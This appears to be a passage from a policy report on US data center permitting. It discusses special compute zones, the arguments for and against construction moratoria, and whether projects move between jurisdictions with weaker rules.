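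In a "special compute zone", the government offers fast approval, and often land or power, to builders that agree to conditions such as strong security against theft of AI models or supplying new clean electricity. These zones suit AI better than ordinary building permits because the conditions can continue after the site opens. Biden's Executive Order 14141 came close to this arrangement. Trump's Executive Order 14318 kept the faster permits and federal sites but revoked the standard conditions.

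A government can use the delay formula to estimate how much it can ask for in return for faster approval. Approval six months sooner is worth about $20 million to the 1 GW builder in the table that owns only land and designs. If the government's conditions, such as clean power or better security, would add hundreds of millions of dollars in costs, that builder will probably build elsewhere unless the zone also offers something scarcer than a permit. A grid connection two years earlier would be worth far more. Most of the regional grid operators already propose earlier connections for data centers with flexible demand.

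Fast-track programs also need public support to last. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, welcomed a $90 billion package of energy and AI investments in July 2025, but later excluded AI projects from the state's accelerated permitting program, according to UA.News. A builder that had scheduled around the program would have lost the faster permitting. A zone might be more stable if residents can see what they get in return, though no American zone has run long enough to test this.

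### The argument over moratoria

In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argue against relying on halts to new construction. As the title indicates, they want governments to hold the companies accountable instead. A halt does not by itself make any existing data center report its water use, pay for its grid upgrades or explain what its customers do.

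Writers with different politics agree with parts of this. The libertarian Cato Institute calls moratoria a "misguided policy sledgehammer" that may leave the underlying problems unsolved. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, describes blocking data centers as a tempting shortcut and argues that the harder task is to build democratic oversight of AI itself.

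The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, defends moratoriums as a way to get better rules. Its *Bans and Moratoriums* recommends at least 180 days, so that officials have time to notify and consult residents. Groton, Connecticut, passed a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet, which led to a permanent ban on those above 12,500 square feet.

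Supporters can also reply to Brookings that only a halt gives a community bargaining power, because a company that already has permission has little reason to negotiate. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began weeks later, according to Fortune. The argument is strongest where zoning allows data centers by right, because the elected board there doesn't vote on them.

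It is weaker where officials can already refuse a project or set conditions, and the cost of waiting may add little to their leverage. By the figures above, a year's halt would cost the owner of an undeveloped 300 MW site about $12 million. New York's draft guidance suggests that such a builder contribute $300 million to the community. A builder would pay that much only if it badly wanted the site and believed the state might otherwise refuse permission permanently.

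Ohio and Virginia got financial commitments from data centers through utility rules, without a statewide halt, so a halt is not the only way to get them. But officials may have been more willing to write these rules because voters were threatening to stop construction altogether. Rystad notes that most of the winning Democratic candidates for governor in 2026 campaigned on making data centers pay their grid costs, not on stopping them.

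A moratorium is easiest to justify when it is short, starts before builders have spent much, and provides staff and a deadline for writing the permanent rules. It can exempt projects that are already far along. According to The Regulatory Review, Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed her state's moratorium only because it did not exempt one approved data center.

### Competition between jurisdictions

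A builder facing stricter rules in one county can move to the next. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* warns that local halts may push projects into neighboring areas with weaker protections, so it favors statewide ones. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* makes the same argument for a nationwide halt, citing a project that moved from Memphis across the state line.

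There is good evidence that projects move. xAI placed its turbines in Mississippi, where regulators did not require permits, Tract found a more willing mayor in Arizona, and some of the demand that Singapore turned away went to Johor. These are individual cases, and land, power and price also influenced at least some of the choices.

A race to lower standards happens only if governments also weaken their rules to attract the projects that move. There is less evidence of this within the United States. West Virginia barred its local governments from regulating data centers, and many states still offer tax breaks. But the share of state data center bills that create or increase incentives has fallen from 32% to 11%, and Rystad finds that states with over half of planned capacity are already covered by rules requiring long financial commitments. Pending or promised rules would raise that share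 to about three-quarters.

Some neighboring communities have responded by tightening their own rules before a displaced project could arrive. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached nearby towns, though it had received no proposal.

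Competition between countries looks more like a race to lower standards. The United States and the European Union have both moved to shorten environmental reviews, and supporters of each change cite the need to build faster. The US has also exempted satellite licenses from environmental review. Domestic industries wanted these changes too, so it is hard to say how much foreign competition contributed to them. National governments also depend less than county boards do on voters near any one site, which may help explain why national rules have loosened while many local ones have tightened.
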